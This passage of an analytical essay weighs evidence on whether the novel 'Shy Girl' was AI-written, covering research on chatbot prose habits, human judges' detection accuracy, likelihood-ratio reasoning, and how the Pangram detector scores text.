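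Two other explanations for the disagreement are more likely. The self-published novel may have existed in several versions. Authors who publish their own books can usually upload a corrected file at any time, and Ballard refers to "early versions" of the novel. Readers may also define "typo" differently. Someone who counts a sentence broken across two lines as a typo will find many more than someone looking only for misspelled words.

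Language models rarely misspell words, so typos suggest that a person typed or altered at least part of the text. Clean spelling is much weaker evidence of AI, because a spell-checker or a competent editor can also produce it. It would be slightly stronger evidence if Ballard's unedited writing were full of mistakes. A Reddit user quoted in The Daily Dot gave up on Ballard's first novel, *Sugar*, after finding the actress Farrah Fawcett's name written as "Farah Faucet". A spell-checker might well miss this, since "faucet" is a word.

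A partly AI-generated book could have both typos and long stretches without any. Someone could test this by marking every misspelling in a self-published copy and checking whether they are more common in the plainer passages than in those full of similes. The reviewers who complained of typos did not record where they found them.

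## Why language models write this way

A language model learns from human text which words usually follow which, so it tends to spell correctly and use stock phrases. Correct spellings are far more common in that text than misspellings, and "silence stretches" is more common than a fresh description of a quiet room. But human writing as a whole is much more varied than chatbot prose, so imitation alone can't explain the sameness that readers complain about. Most of that sameness comes from the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

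### How training narrows the prose

Developers first train a model on a large collection of human text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next, and training raises the probability of the one the writer used. This produces a base model, which continues a passage in the same kind of writing, whether it is a legal brief or a ghost story.

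A base model may continue a question with more questions, so developers train it on example answers that teach it to do what users ask. These examples have their own style and vary much less than the text the model first learned from. The conference paper *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* finds that this training pulls a model's output toward the narrower range of the examples, and that the effect is stronger in larger models.

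After that, people compare answers to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people chose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that the raters' biases, including a bias toward wordiness, easily pass into the model. A model trained on such ratings might well pad a scene, which would explain the compressible prose that Smith noticed.

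Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also favor familiar wording. They compared 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers that raters had scored as equally correct, and measured familiarity by the probability a base model gave each answer. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The strength of this bias, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean that familiarity made no difference.

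Among answers of equal quality, according to their mathematics, preference training raises each answer's original probability to a power γ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The power is

γ = 1 + α/β

where β measures how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so likely answers gain probability and unlikely ones lose it. This matters a lot in fiction, because a scene can usually continue in many equally good ways, and familiarity then breaks the tie.

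Zhang and colleagues also had an open model, Tülu 3, continue poems at successive stages of its training. They scored how much the continuations differed from one another, with 100 percent as the maximum. The score fell from 45.4 percent for the base model to 20.8 percent after training on example answers, and to 10.8 percent after training on preferences. About 70 percent of the drop happened before the preference stage, so the raters' taste for familiar text explains only part of it.

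A model can develop a habit that is uncommon in its training text. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for 20,000 stories, with prompts as simple as "Write a story." Half of the stories had a lighthouse, and the name Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels. At least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "Elias" and "Elara", appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories.

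One of the models, OLMo 3, has public training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. Only about 4 percent of the stories in its later training contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0 percent among the example answers, 8.0 percent in the preference data and 10.9 percent in a final stage of reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno speculate, but did not test, that training steers models away from the adult content and copyrighted characters in many of the other stories, leaving harmless characters such as lighthouse keepers.

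The names Gia, Nathan and Kennedy are not on the list of 11 words, but that is hardly evidence that a person wrote *Shy Girl*, because anyone who gave a chatbot an existing plot and characters would have supplied the names.

### From a mild preference to a repeated phrase

The table uses invented probabilities for the next word a model might write after "His voice was" and limits the choice to five words. It applies the formula to single words, although Zhang and colleagues derived it for whole answers.

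| Next word | Base model | Mild sharpening (γ = 2) | Strong sharpening (γ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sharp | 30% | 40% | 57% |
| low | 25% | 28% | 27% |
| flat | 20% | 18% | 11% |
| hoarse | 15% | 10% | 4% |
| thin | 10% | 4% | 1% |

In a short story with ten such descriptions, mild sharpening would raise the expected number of "sharp" voices from three to four, which readers would be unlikely to notice. In a novel with 300, mild sharpening would raise the expected number from 90 to 120, and strong sharpening would raise it to 171.

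Sharpening increases the frequency of a phrase more than that of a single word, because the model has to choose every word in the phrase. If each word of a three-word phrase has a 30 percent chance, the whole phrase has a 2.7 percent chance and appears about eight times in 300 opportunities. Mild sharpening that raises each word's chance to 40 percent makes the single word a third more common but more than doubles the phrase's frequency, to about 19 times. At 57 percent per word, the phrase appears about 56 times.

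Repetition may also lead to more repetition, because a model's earlier sentences become part of the text it continues. An article in Scientific American suggests that models may be "priming" themselves with words they use repeatedly. Someone who generates a novel scene by scene and never rereads it won't remove the repeated words before the model continues from them.

This arithmetic explains how a model could produce 186 uses of "sharp", but it also applies to a person with a favorite word and no editor, so a model isn't the only plausible source. Users can also get different prose from the same model, depending on how they prompt it. When Zhang and colleagues asked for several responses with their probabilities, instead of a single response, the creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

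### Models available by February 2025

Any model that worded or edited the self-published edition must have existed by February 2025. The most relevant measurements are those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave each model about 500 words of a human text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human had written next. Their main collection has 8,290 usable texts from six genres, including fiction.

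GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as the human writers. It used phrasal coordination, in which "and" joins two words of the same kind, 1.9 times as often. The base versions of Llama 3 stayed fairly close to human rates, but the chatbot versions did not. This is good evidence that much of the style comes from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Making the models larger did not bring them closer to human prose.

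Critics of *Shy Girl* have said little about either construction, but both appear in its opening, in pairs such as "brittle and sharp" and in the run of participles as Nathan enters. The participles would be more useful to count across the whole book, since their ratio is much larger.

The differences in vocabulary are larger but harder to apply. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as the human writers, "unspoken" 102 times, "palpable" 95 times and "unravel" 83 times. The count for "unravel" includes its other forms. *Shy Girl* introduces its heroine as "thirty, alone, and unraveling", but one use doesn't prove that AI wrote the novel. The ratios also combine all six genres, and Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words are often unremarkable in fiction but conspicuous elsewhere.

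"Sharp" is not among the ten most overused words that the paper lists for any of its six models. Models may still overuse it, because a list of the highest ratios of model use to human use will mostly contain words that people seldom use. A model could use a common adjective twice as often as people do without the word coming near the top.

Reinhart and colleagues released the list in October 2024, four months before the novel came out, so they didn't choose its words to fit the book. Someone could count "palpable", "unspoken", "fleeting" and "solace" in the self-published edition and in comparable human-written horror. A large difference in frequency would be better evidence than any number of voices described as "sharp".

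Two studies of the older GPT-4 concern fiction. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes 100 continuations of a short story by Franz Kafka, which repeat plot elements as well as words such as "bakery". In the other study, which appears in Alex Reinhart's annotated reading list *llm style*, Kirilloff and colleagues asked GPT-4 to imitate ten nineteenth-century authors. They found that it overdid features that readers might consider literary and wrote longer, more complex sentences than the originals. That resembles the complaint that *Shy Girl* is overwritten, although the novel's critics do not object to long sentences.

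*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) counted overused phrases in 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each model and divided each phrase's frequency by its frequency in human writing, mostly amateur fiction from Reddit and old books from Project Gutenberg. Of the paper's three main models, only Llama 3.3 is older than the novel. The most striking figures come from Google's Gemma 3, released in March 2025, which described hearts hammering against ribs 1,192 times as often as the human sample did, and slightly trembling voices 731 times as often.

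Some of the models used sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as human writers. This is the clearest numerical support for any single sign on the critics' lists, but it is weak evidence without many examples from the novel, and published coverage quotes only a few. None of the overused phrases the paper highlights matches those critics quote from *Shy Girl*. Overused phrases also differ between model families, so a phrase that helps identify one chatbot's writing may not help identify another's.

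### Adjectives, threes and descriptions in later studies

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) gives some support to the complaint about adjectives. Adjectives were 33 percent more frequent in essays written with language models than in essays people wrote themselves. When the researchers asked models for only minimal edits to existing essays, the models increased adjective use by 40 to 87 percent. Human revisers typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 percent.

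If Ballard's account is right and an acquaintance ran her manuscript through a chatbot, the chatbot could have added many of the adjectives to sentences she had written. Readers therefore can't use a high density of adjectives to tell an AI-generated novel from an AI-assisted one. However, the editing result comes from essays, which are a poor guide to horror fiction. The same edits also cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent, which would be an odd change to make to a novel narrated in the first person.

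*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative texts by AI with 75 by human experts. The AI texts used groups of three at nearly twice the experts' rate. All four AI models in the study were newer than *Shy Girl*, and the texts were nonfiction. Even if the ratio were the same in novels, a human author who likes groups of three could use them as often as a chatbot does.

The largest comparison of human and AI fiction is *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), which mentions *Shy Girl* in its introduction. The researchers took 10,272 human stories from anthologies, used a language model to help write a matching prompt for each one, and had five recent models write stories from the same prompts. The stories average about 4,750 words. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models, then answered a fixed set of questions about every story, including those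 it had written. On a small sample, its answers agreed well with those of human annotators.

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion conveyed through bodily sensations | 81% | 38% | 2.1 |
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% | 1.5 |
| Imagery based on smell | 82% | 57% | 1.4 |
| Emotions named outright | 8% | 29% | 0.3 |

The likelihood ratio is the AI share divided by the human share, so a feature with a ratio below 1 is a sign of human writing.

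Describing emotion as a physical sensation is the strongest sign of AI in the table, and the opening of *Shy Girl* does this when Gia's ache becomes "a second heartbeat in my ribs". The Reddit poster's objection to smells has much weaker support, since more than half of the human stories include them too. Smith complained that the novel's dialogue states feelings outright, but in this sample the human stories did that more often. They also jumped around in time more often, so the sudden move to "Year One" fits Smith's guess that a person devised the plot.

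Evidence on similes is limited. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) reports that human annotators found similes in all 100 texts GPT-4.1 wrote. But the texts are in Persian, and the result doesn't show how many similes follow an action, which was the Reddit poster's complaint.

*How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) comes closest to measuring silence and humming. It finds that four models devote more of their fiction than human authors do to perceived space, meaning the setting as a character senses it, and less to space in which characters act. A silent room with a humming light would presumably count as perceived space, but so would many other descriptions. The study therefore doesn't show whether silence itself is a sign of AI.

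### Repeated wording and padding

Repetition in general is better supported as a sign of AI writing. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) finds that people use a larger vocabulary than language models and vary their phrases more. The phrase "one of the most" appears 2,787 times in its AI-generated collection and 870 times in its large human one. The finding makes the repetition of "silence stretches" in *Shy Girl* somewhat more suspicious, but does not show that the phrase itself is typical of chatbots.

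The editor who recognized "His amusement curled like smoke" from other books made a more specific claim. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) describes a way to investigate it. Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute, has software that searches huge text collections for exact phrases. Tuhin Chakrabarty's research group used it with Google Books to look for expressions that occur in no more than five books and nowhere in a large sample of the web. The group then measured how much of various novels consisted of these expressions, whether borrowed or shared by coincidence.

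| Group of books | Text covered by rare shared expressions |
|---|---|
| Top-selling self-published, substantial AI text detected | 41.6% |
| Top-selling self-published, no AI text detected | 37.2% |
| Award-winning or nominated literature | 19.1% |

The books with detected AI text differ from the other self-published books by only 4.4 percentage points. The gap between self-published books without detected AI text and prize-level literature is about four times as large, so a critic who knows mostly literary fiction could easily mistake common features of self-published genre novels for signs of AI. The grouping depends on an AI detector, and any errors it made would make the comparison less accurate.

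Padding is harder to count than phrases. In Shaib and colleagues' *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), five professional copy editors marked faults in news articles and answers to questions. They disagreed more about how to label a fault than about which words contained it. Several editors could mark up *Shy Girl* the same way, alongside human-written horror and without knowing which was which. This would be a fairer test of the compressibility Smith describes than one reader's impression.

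None of these studies gives a rate for "sharp" or for the template "No ___, no ___: just ___". They also don't measure broken page layout, continuity errors such as Gia's forgotten illness, or the noun phrases after commas that fill the novel's opening. Some of these may be excellent signs of AI, but the evidence for them so far is readers' impressions of chatbot prose.

There is also very little research on whole novels. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes its laboratory's evaluation of complete AI-generated novels as among the first. The preliminary finding is that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on how people access it, what they ask for and how they organize the work. Rates measured in 500-word continuations or 5,000-word stories may therefore not apply to a novel that someone assembled over weeks.

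### How newer models differ

Some of the signs are already going out of date. Russell and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em dashes than its predecessors. According to the reading list *llm style*, Mansfield and colleagues found that GPT-4o used much more language of approval and admiration than human writers, while GPT-5's writing was emotionally flatter. A melodramatic book from early 2025 would therefore fit the older model better, although the study covered several genres and did not examine melodrama.

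In a study of 4,820 psychology students' reports in Britain, eight words associated with ChatGPT became much more common in 2023 and 2024, then declined in 2025. The models may have changed, or students may have learned which words to delete. Either way, the absence of such words from a recent text is weak evidence that a person wrote it.

Dense prose may be a newer problem. Clark and colleagues (2026) find that language models stack up more nouns than people do and often use longer, harder constructions. In an experiment, training a model to be brief made some of these constructions more common. Dense writing is nearly the opposite of the padded prose in *Shy Girl*, so readers who know AI writing mainly from recent chatbots could look for the wrong faults in a book from February 2025.

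Other habits have lasted. The name "Elara" was among the most overused words in Gemma 3's fiction in 2025, and Hamilton and Mimno still found it in 13 percent of the stories they collected from models available in April 2026.

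## Whether readers can tell AI prose from bad human prose

Studies of how AI models write compare averages over thousands of texts, but a reader of *Shy Girl* has only one book to judge. In experiments, most people do little better than chance at identifying AI prose, while a few experienced judges do extremely well. Most of these experiments used professional writing as the comparison, which is easier to tell from AI prose than lightly edited genre fiction is.

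### Experiments on human judges

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer paid freelancers to read nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words and decide whether a person or a language model had written each one. Half of the articles came from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic. A model wrote each of the others from the title and subtitle of a human-written article.

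Four of the judges rarely used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. On the first 60 articles, they identified 57 percent of the AI articles but mistook about 52 percent of the human ones for AI. Five judges who regularly used models for writing or editing identified 93 percent of the AI articles and mistook 3 percent of the human ones for AI. These five then judged 240 more articles, including some that a model had written with instructions to avoid the known signs of AI. Their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

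The five were not typical ChatGPT users. To find four of them, the researchers recruited ten freelancers who often used models and had worked as writers or editors, then tested them on five articles that had fooled most of the original judges. Half of the recruits passed, and four of those scored at least 90 percent on the full set of 60. Their results on that first set therefore partly reflect selection, but the majority vote stayed accurate in later rounds, which used new articles. Individual experts were less reliable. One labeled 30 percent of the human articles in the second round as AI-written, and another missed every AI article in the last round.

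This matters for *Shy Girl* because two of its best-known accusers, on Reddit and Goodreads, are anonymous and say they are editors. Three of the four poor judges also worked with text, one of them as a copywriter and author. Confidence doesn't help much to identify a good judge either, since the poor judges rated their own confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average and the good ones at 4.4. The Goodreads editor who was "quite certain" that ChatGPT wrote the novel could belong to either group.

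Readers of poetry and news did about as badly as the poor judges. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates each read six poems, three by established poets and three by a language model. They identified the authorship correctly 51 percent of the time. For *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), Loth, Kappes and Pahl collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably identify the work of any of six models.

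The table gives likelihood ratios for two of these experiments, with a judge's verdict of "AI" as the feature. The figures for the experienced judges are averages over all five rounds.

| Judges and texts | "AI" verdicts on AI texts | "AI" verdicts on human texts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced judges, articles | 57% | 52% | 1.1 |
| Experienced judges, articles | 87% | 6% | 15.5 |
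| Humanities students and graduates, poems | 48% | 46% | 1.04 |

An accusation from someone in the first or third group is almost worthless as evidence, but one from someone in the second group is strong evidence if that person judges novels as accurately as articles.

### A test with fantasy novelists

The nearest thing to a public test on genre fiction is an informal one reported in Lawrence (2025), *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*. It used eight very short fantasy stories, four by ChatGPT and four by established novelists, including Lawrence. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* gives their length as about 350 words each. Some 3,000 people voted on whether the first story was by a person or a machine, and fewer voted on the later ones. The voters as a group got three stories right and three wrong, and were split on the other two. They also rated the AI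 stories higher on average.

In the most relevant result, a sizeable majority wrongly thought that a story by the fantasy novelist Janny Wurts was written by AI. Commenters identify it as the first of the eight, and one complained of "purple prose" and the lack of a point, which the commenter associated with AI. These complaints, which misled readers here, are close to those made about *Shy Girl*.

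Some readers may be much better at this than the crowd, but one perfect score is weak evidence of that. The post *How I tell human and AI flash fiction apart* describes a perfect score, apparently on the same eight stories, and calls the task easy. Someone guessing at random would get all eight right about once in 256 attempts, so if all 1,129 people who rated the last story had guessed on every story, about four would have had perfect scores.

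Judging the quality of the writing would not have separated the AI stories from the human ones either. The Thing of Things blog post *AIs can beat human fiction writers* finds one of the AI stories dull but coherent, with a well-developed motif of fire and heat, and finds the human stories no better than the AI ones. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) report that readers can prefer AI prose to that of professional writers when they compare pairs of excerpts without knowing which came from a model. Even if the prose in *Shy Girl* is bad, that is therefore weak evidence that AI wrote it.

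### From short texts to a whole novel

A novel ought to be easier to judge in some ways. Lawrence says that AI fiction starts to lose coherence as it gets longer, and expects that the humans would have clearly won with novellas of 20,000 words. FlowingData (2026) makes a similar point about a New York Times quiz that asked readers which of two passages they preferred. The passages were too short to need sustained coherence, where human writers should have an advantage. A novel is long enough for a reader to notice a phrase coming back for the tenth time, or an illness that the author seems to have forgotten, but a 350-word passage is not.

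Other differences make a novel harder to judge. Each text in these experiments was written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, though some of the AI texts were then rewritten automatically. *Shy Girl* may be a mixture, and a person may have revised any parts that a model wrote. Some of the experts' clues also apply to journalism rather than fiction. In 22 percent of their explanations, the experts mentioned quotations that sounded too formal or too much like the rest of the article.

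The greatest obstacle to applying these studies to *Shy Girl* is their choice of human writers. National magazines employ editors, and Lawrence's novelists and the established poets are all professionals. A judge who can easily tell ChatGPT from National Geographic might still mistake a beginner who overuses similes for an AI. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer ran a small pilot with 30 amateur stories from Reddit and AI stories on the same prompts. The four inexperienced judges detected 62.5 percent of the AI stories, and the averages imply that the fifth judge, who later became one of the experts, detected about 97 percent. But the researchers thought many of the differences were superficial, because the Reddit authors used capitals for emphasis and wrote "u" for "you". *Shy Girl* has no such signs, so even this pilot is a poor guide to how often a good judge would mistake an amateur's careful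 but overwrought prose for AI writing.

### "AI-generated" as a complaint about quality

Readers sometimes use "AI-generated" to mean that a book is bad. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) covers 863 reviews that gave Amazon nonfiction bestsellers three stars or fewer. Software flagged 38 as likely accusations of AI authorship, and a closer look confirmed that 36 were. Seven of those 36 gave no evidence. The most common evidence was prose style, and one reviewer cited em dashes and "three point sentences", much as the critics of *Shy Girl* do.

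Two reviewers accused books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, of being written by AI. These are only two cases, but the accusations were certainly wrong, and the reviewers had presumably noticed something real about the writing. Several reviewers took bad grammar as a sign of AI, whereas the experts in the article experiment took flawless grammar as one.

Readers also seem more likely to suspect AI when they already have it in mind. Among reviewers who complained strongly of shallow content, 13 percent blamed AI when the book was about AI, compared with 4.4 percent when it was about gardening, history or self-help. The books differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive. Readers who opened *Shy Girl* after January 2026 often had AI in mind because someone had told them a chatbot wrote it.

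Dibia gives more weight to accusations when several reviewers independently point to concrete evidence, such as an author who does not seem to exist. *Shy Girl* has many accusers, but they mostly cite style, and many had seen the same video. Their number is therefore a poor measure of how strong the evidence is.

### Combining several signs

Even if each sign is weak, several together might be convincing. The standard way to combine them uses odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

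odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Before considering the evidence in the text, the odds that AI wrote a novel depend on the base rate, the share of comparable books that are AI-generated. As an invented example, suppose the base rate is 10 percent and a novel has three tells: many similes, adjectives and groups of three. Suppose also that each tell appears in 60 percent of AI-generated novels and 30 percent of human ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 2.

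If the tells are independent, a novel with many similes is no more likely than another novel by the same kind of writer, human or machine, to have many adjectives. The three ratios then multiply:

1/9 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8/9

Odds of 8 to 9 equal a probability of 8/17, or about 47 percent. In a collection of 1,000 novels, about 22 of the 100 generated by AI and 24 of the 900 written by people would have all three tells.

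But all three could be symptoms of a single florid style. In the extreme case they always appear together, and a reader who has noticed the similes learns nothing more from the adjectives or the threes. The likelihood ratio counts only once:

1/9 × 2 = 2/9

All three tells would now appear in 60 of the AI-generated novels and 270 of the human ones, so the probability that a novel with all three is AI-generated would be 2/11, or about 18 percent. The novel has the same tells in both cases, but the conclusion differs because it depends on how often those tells occur together in other books.

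The base rate matters about as much:

| Base rate | Tells from one florid style | Three independent tells |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 30% |
| 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 20% | 33% | 67% |

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre books released between January 2023 and March 2026. The detector classified more than a quarter of the text as AI in 20 percent of all the books and in 10 percent of the top 5 percent by early sales. AI text appeared later and to a smaller extent in the group that includes horror than in the other genres. Ten percent is therefore a reasonable guess at the base rate for popular horror novels from early 2025, although it depends on the detector's accuracy and on how much AI text makes a book count as AI-generated.

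The tells in *Shy Girl* are probably only partly independent of one another, and some probably come mostly from a single style. A writer who wants every moment to feel intense will use many adjectives and many similes. The cage that latches in one scene and locks in another has a different cause, so it would add more to the case if it were a good sign of AI. Someone could measure the dependence by counting several tells in a large set of human-written horror novels and checking which ones become more common together.

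A fair calculation also has to include the tells a novel lacks. In the invented example, 40 percent of AI-generated novels and 70 percent of human ones lack any given tell, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 40/70, or about 0.57. One tell that is present and one that is absent have a combined ratio of 2 × 0.57, or about 1.1, so they nearly cancel out. Critics seldom list the tells they looked for and did not find, which makes the case look stronger than it is.

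The same formula works for an expert's opinion. With a base rate of 10 percent, an accusation from a judge with the ratio of 15.5 from the article experiment would raise the probability of AI authorship to about 63 percent, while one from an inexperienced judge would raise it to about 11 percent. A reader who uses an expert's verdict and then also multiplies by the ratios for the tells behind it would count those tells twice.

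### Human reasons for the same style

The more common these signs are in human writing, the weaker they are as evidence of AI. The most obvious reason they might be common is that people overwrite, and some readers reward it, as the early praise for the novel's similes shows.

Ballard also says that she likes this kind of prose. In an August 2025 interview with the website Bookstr, she described her style as lyrical, feverish and introspective, and said she cared less about plot than about "what it feels like to live inside a body". The interview took place five months before the frankie's shelf video, so she is unlikely to have invented the preference in response. Her taste could explain the similes, the melodramatic adjectives and the heartbeat in Gia's ribs without AI. It does not rule out AI, though, because an author who likes feverish prose might also ask a chatbot for it, or approve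 it when an editor sends it back.

Genre matters for the same reason. In *StoryScope*, Russell and colleagues found bodily sensations more often in AI stories than in human ones. But physical sensation is the subject of a novel about a woman whose body seems to be turning into a dog's, and people who write similar books presumably describe it often too. The likelihood ratio for bodily sensations would probably be lower if the comparison included only horror.

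People may also have started picking up the habits of chatbots. The Drey Dossier, a newsletter that defends Ballard, cites a study by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development of hundreds of thousands of video transcripts. According to the newsletter, the researchers found that people were absorbing AI phrasing into their speech, whether or not they used AI to write. ChatGPT had been available for more than two years when *Shy Girl* came out, so Ballard could have absorbed some of it. Speech in videos is very different from horror fiction, though, and some of the speakers may have been reading scripts that a chatbot wrote. Other novelists would also have absorbed AI phrasing, so this explains a general change in style better than it explains why readers singled out one book.

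Liza Libes, quoted in Miller's Book Review, calls AI writing "virtually indistinguishable from all the other MFA slop" that publishers release. (An MFA here is a graduate degree in creative writing.) The reviewer, an editor for nearly three decades, rightly agrees that people write plenty of bad prose without AI. But Libes blames minimalism, especially the cutting of long sentences and digressions, while critics of *Shy Girl* complain of ornament and padding, which are nearly the opposite faults. If a human tradition explains the book's style, self-published genre fiction is a more likely source than creative-writing programs.

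### Whether density and combination answer the objection

Foster, in *Tried by Algorithm*, accepts that the evidence against Ballard is real but objects to how people used it. Foster argues that once a community suspects an author, its members check whether each new detail fits the accusation rather than whether the accusation is true. Spotting patterns is a legitimate way to begin an investigation, but the frankie's shelf video presented it as forensic analysis. Foster, who writes with AI tools, also points out that detectors trained to find similar patterns do not independently confirm one another's results. Several tells that come from one style are not independent evidence either.

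Confirmation bias cannot explain every complaint or suspicion, since some readers criticized the repetition or suspected AI months before the video. How much an accusation changes readers' opinion of the prose is also unclear. *Know Your Author* (2026) tested people's reactions to short fiction that was labeled as human-written, labeled as AI-written, or unlabeled. The average ratings were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, and differences that small could easily be chance. However, the experiment measured how much people liked a story, while Foster is worried about how they interpret its details. Readers who are told that AI wrote a story could enjoy a simile as much as other readers do and still treat it as evidence of AI.

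The critics' best reply is that they accuse *Shy Girl* because it has so many similes, alongside many other signs, rather than because of any one simile. They are right that frequency matters. If few human authors used "sharp" as often as the novel does, that one sign could have a likelihood ratio of 8, as strong as three independent signs with a ratio of 2 each.

Software can also separate human stories from AI ones more accurately when it combines many features. *StoryScope* trained software to do this and scored it on a scale where 100 is perfect. It scored 84.8 with 30 features of the storytelling, 93.2 with 257, and 96.0 with 47 more, mostly of style. Most of the final score came from the first 30 features, partly because the later ones had less room to improve it and partly, no doubt, because many of them overlapped with the first 30.

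Human judges also do better when they combine different clues. Individually, the five experts in the article experiment detected an average of 87 percent of the AI articles, but their majority vote detected 99 percent. One expert looked at how an article flowed, another at whether the quotations sounded natural, and none saw the others' answers. The critics of *Shy Girl*, by contrast, read and watched one another's work and focused on many of the same features.

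So the reply works for signs that have different causes or are extremely rare in human writing. It is much weaker for a long list of similes, adjectives and groups of three, since an author who overuses one may well overuse them all. The signs in *Shy Girl* give a convincing impression of AI writing, but critics still lack a comparison with human-written, self-published horror, which could show that the signs are much more likely in AI prose than in human prose.

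### Comparison with Ballard's other books

Critics could compare *Shy Girl* with other novelists' work or with Ballard's own, but none appears to have published a systematic comparison. Comparing it with her own work would require choosing a list of features in advance, then counting them in *Shy Girl*, in her first novel, *Sugar*, and in anything she published before ChatGPT's release. Prose would be a better basis for comparison than poetry, because even a restrained poet may use more similes in verse than in a novel.

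If the novelist used similes and groups of three just as often before ChatGPT came out, they would be almost no evidence that AI wrote Shy Girl, because they would be habits she already had. A match with her later work would be less informative, since a chatbot could have contributed to both.

A sudden change in style could mean that a model wrote or rewrote *Shy Girl*, but authors also change their style deliberately, and human editors can change it too. Gia, for example, might need a more feverish voice than an earlier narrator. A change in many unrelated habits at once, including small ones such as comma placement, would be more suspicious than an increase in similes alone.

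Language models can now identify some authors from a single text, but this is unlikely to help in Ballard's case. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of all 15 stories by authors with more than a million Goodreads ratings. A related model, Opus 5.5, failed to name the writer of any of 91 stories by people it did not know. *Shy Girl* has about 5,000 ratings. A model might recognize its plot from news coverage, but that would not show who wrote the sentences. A useful test would therefore have to supply samples of Ballard's earlier prose.

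Desai and colleagues also found that rewriting a text with AI only partly hides its author. If a chatbot rewrote Ballard's manuscript, as she says happened, some of her habits may survive in the published book. Finding them would suggest that she wrote a draft, but would not show who put it through the chatbot. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) separates three tasks that are easy to confuse here: classifying a text as machine-like, working out what process produced it, and certifying that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. Ballard's other books could help with the first and perhaps the second. The most useful text for the third would be a reliably dated draft of *Shy Girl* from before the acquaintance edited it. If the similes and threes were already there, the editing could not have introduced them.

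## The AI detector's finding of 78 percent

Pangram, an AI detector, classified 78 percent of the text of *Shy Girl* as AI-generated, which became the most quoted number in the affair. The figure is a share of the book, not the probability that someone used AI on it. If a chatbot wrote a tenth of a novel, a perfect detector would report 10 percent, even if the evidence about that tenth was overwhelming. The essayist deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, complains that many people read the percentage as a level of confidence, which Pangram reports separately.

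### What Pangram learns from

Pangram is a neural network, a program that developers train by adjusting its internal values until it gives the right answers on a large set of examples. Its developers pair each human text with a matching text of the same length, tone and topic, written by a language model. According to Pangram's explanation, *How does Pangram work?*, the human texts date from 2021 or earlier, before chatbots were common. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) lists books and creative writing among them, along with essays, reviews, news and scientific papers.

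Without the pairs, the detector could learn to tell AI stories from human ones by their subject matter. If most of the AI stories had lighthouses and most of the human ones did not, it could do well in training by checking for lighthouses. When a human scene about a dog cage is paired with an AI scene about the same dog cage, only the writing differs.

According to the *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), the developers then run the detector on a large pool of human text and collect the false positives, meaning human passages that it wrongly classifies as AI-generated. They add these passages and AI counterparts of them to the training set, then train the detector again. This concentrates the training on the human writing that most resembles a chatbot's. It also reduced errors on emails, which the developers had deliberately left out of training. This suggests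 the method may help with other kinds of writing that the training set covers thinly, which may include self-published horror.

### From passages to a percentage

Pangram 3.1, released on January 16, 2026, was probably the version that scanned *Shy Girl*. It can process at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so it has to divide a novel. Emi and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows:

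1. The software covers the text with overlapping windows of a fixed size and calculates how likely each one is to be AI-generated.
2. Where a result is uncertain, or two neighboring windows disagree, it scores smaller windows to find the boundary between human and AI text.
3. It converts the window scores into scores for sentences, then joins neighboring sentences with similar scores into longer passages.
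4. Each passage receives a label: human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or AI-generated. It also receives a confidence level of high, medium or low.

The documentation for Pangram's Python package, which lets programmers use the detector, defines the final figures as the fraction of the text that falls in each class. In a 65,000-word novel, 78.4 percent would be about 51,000 words.

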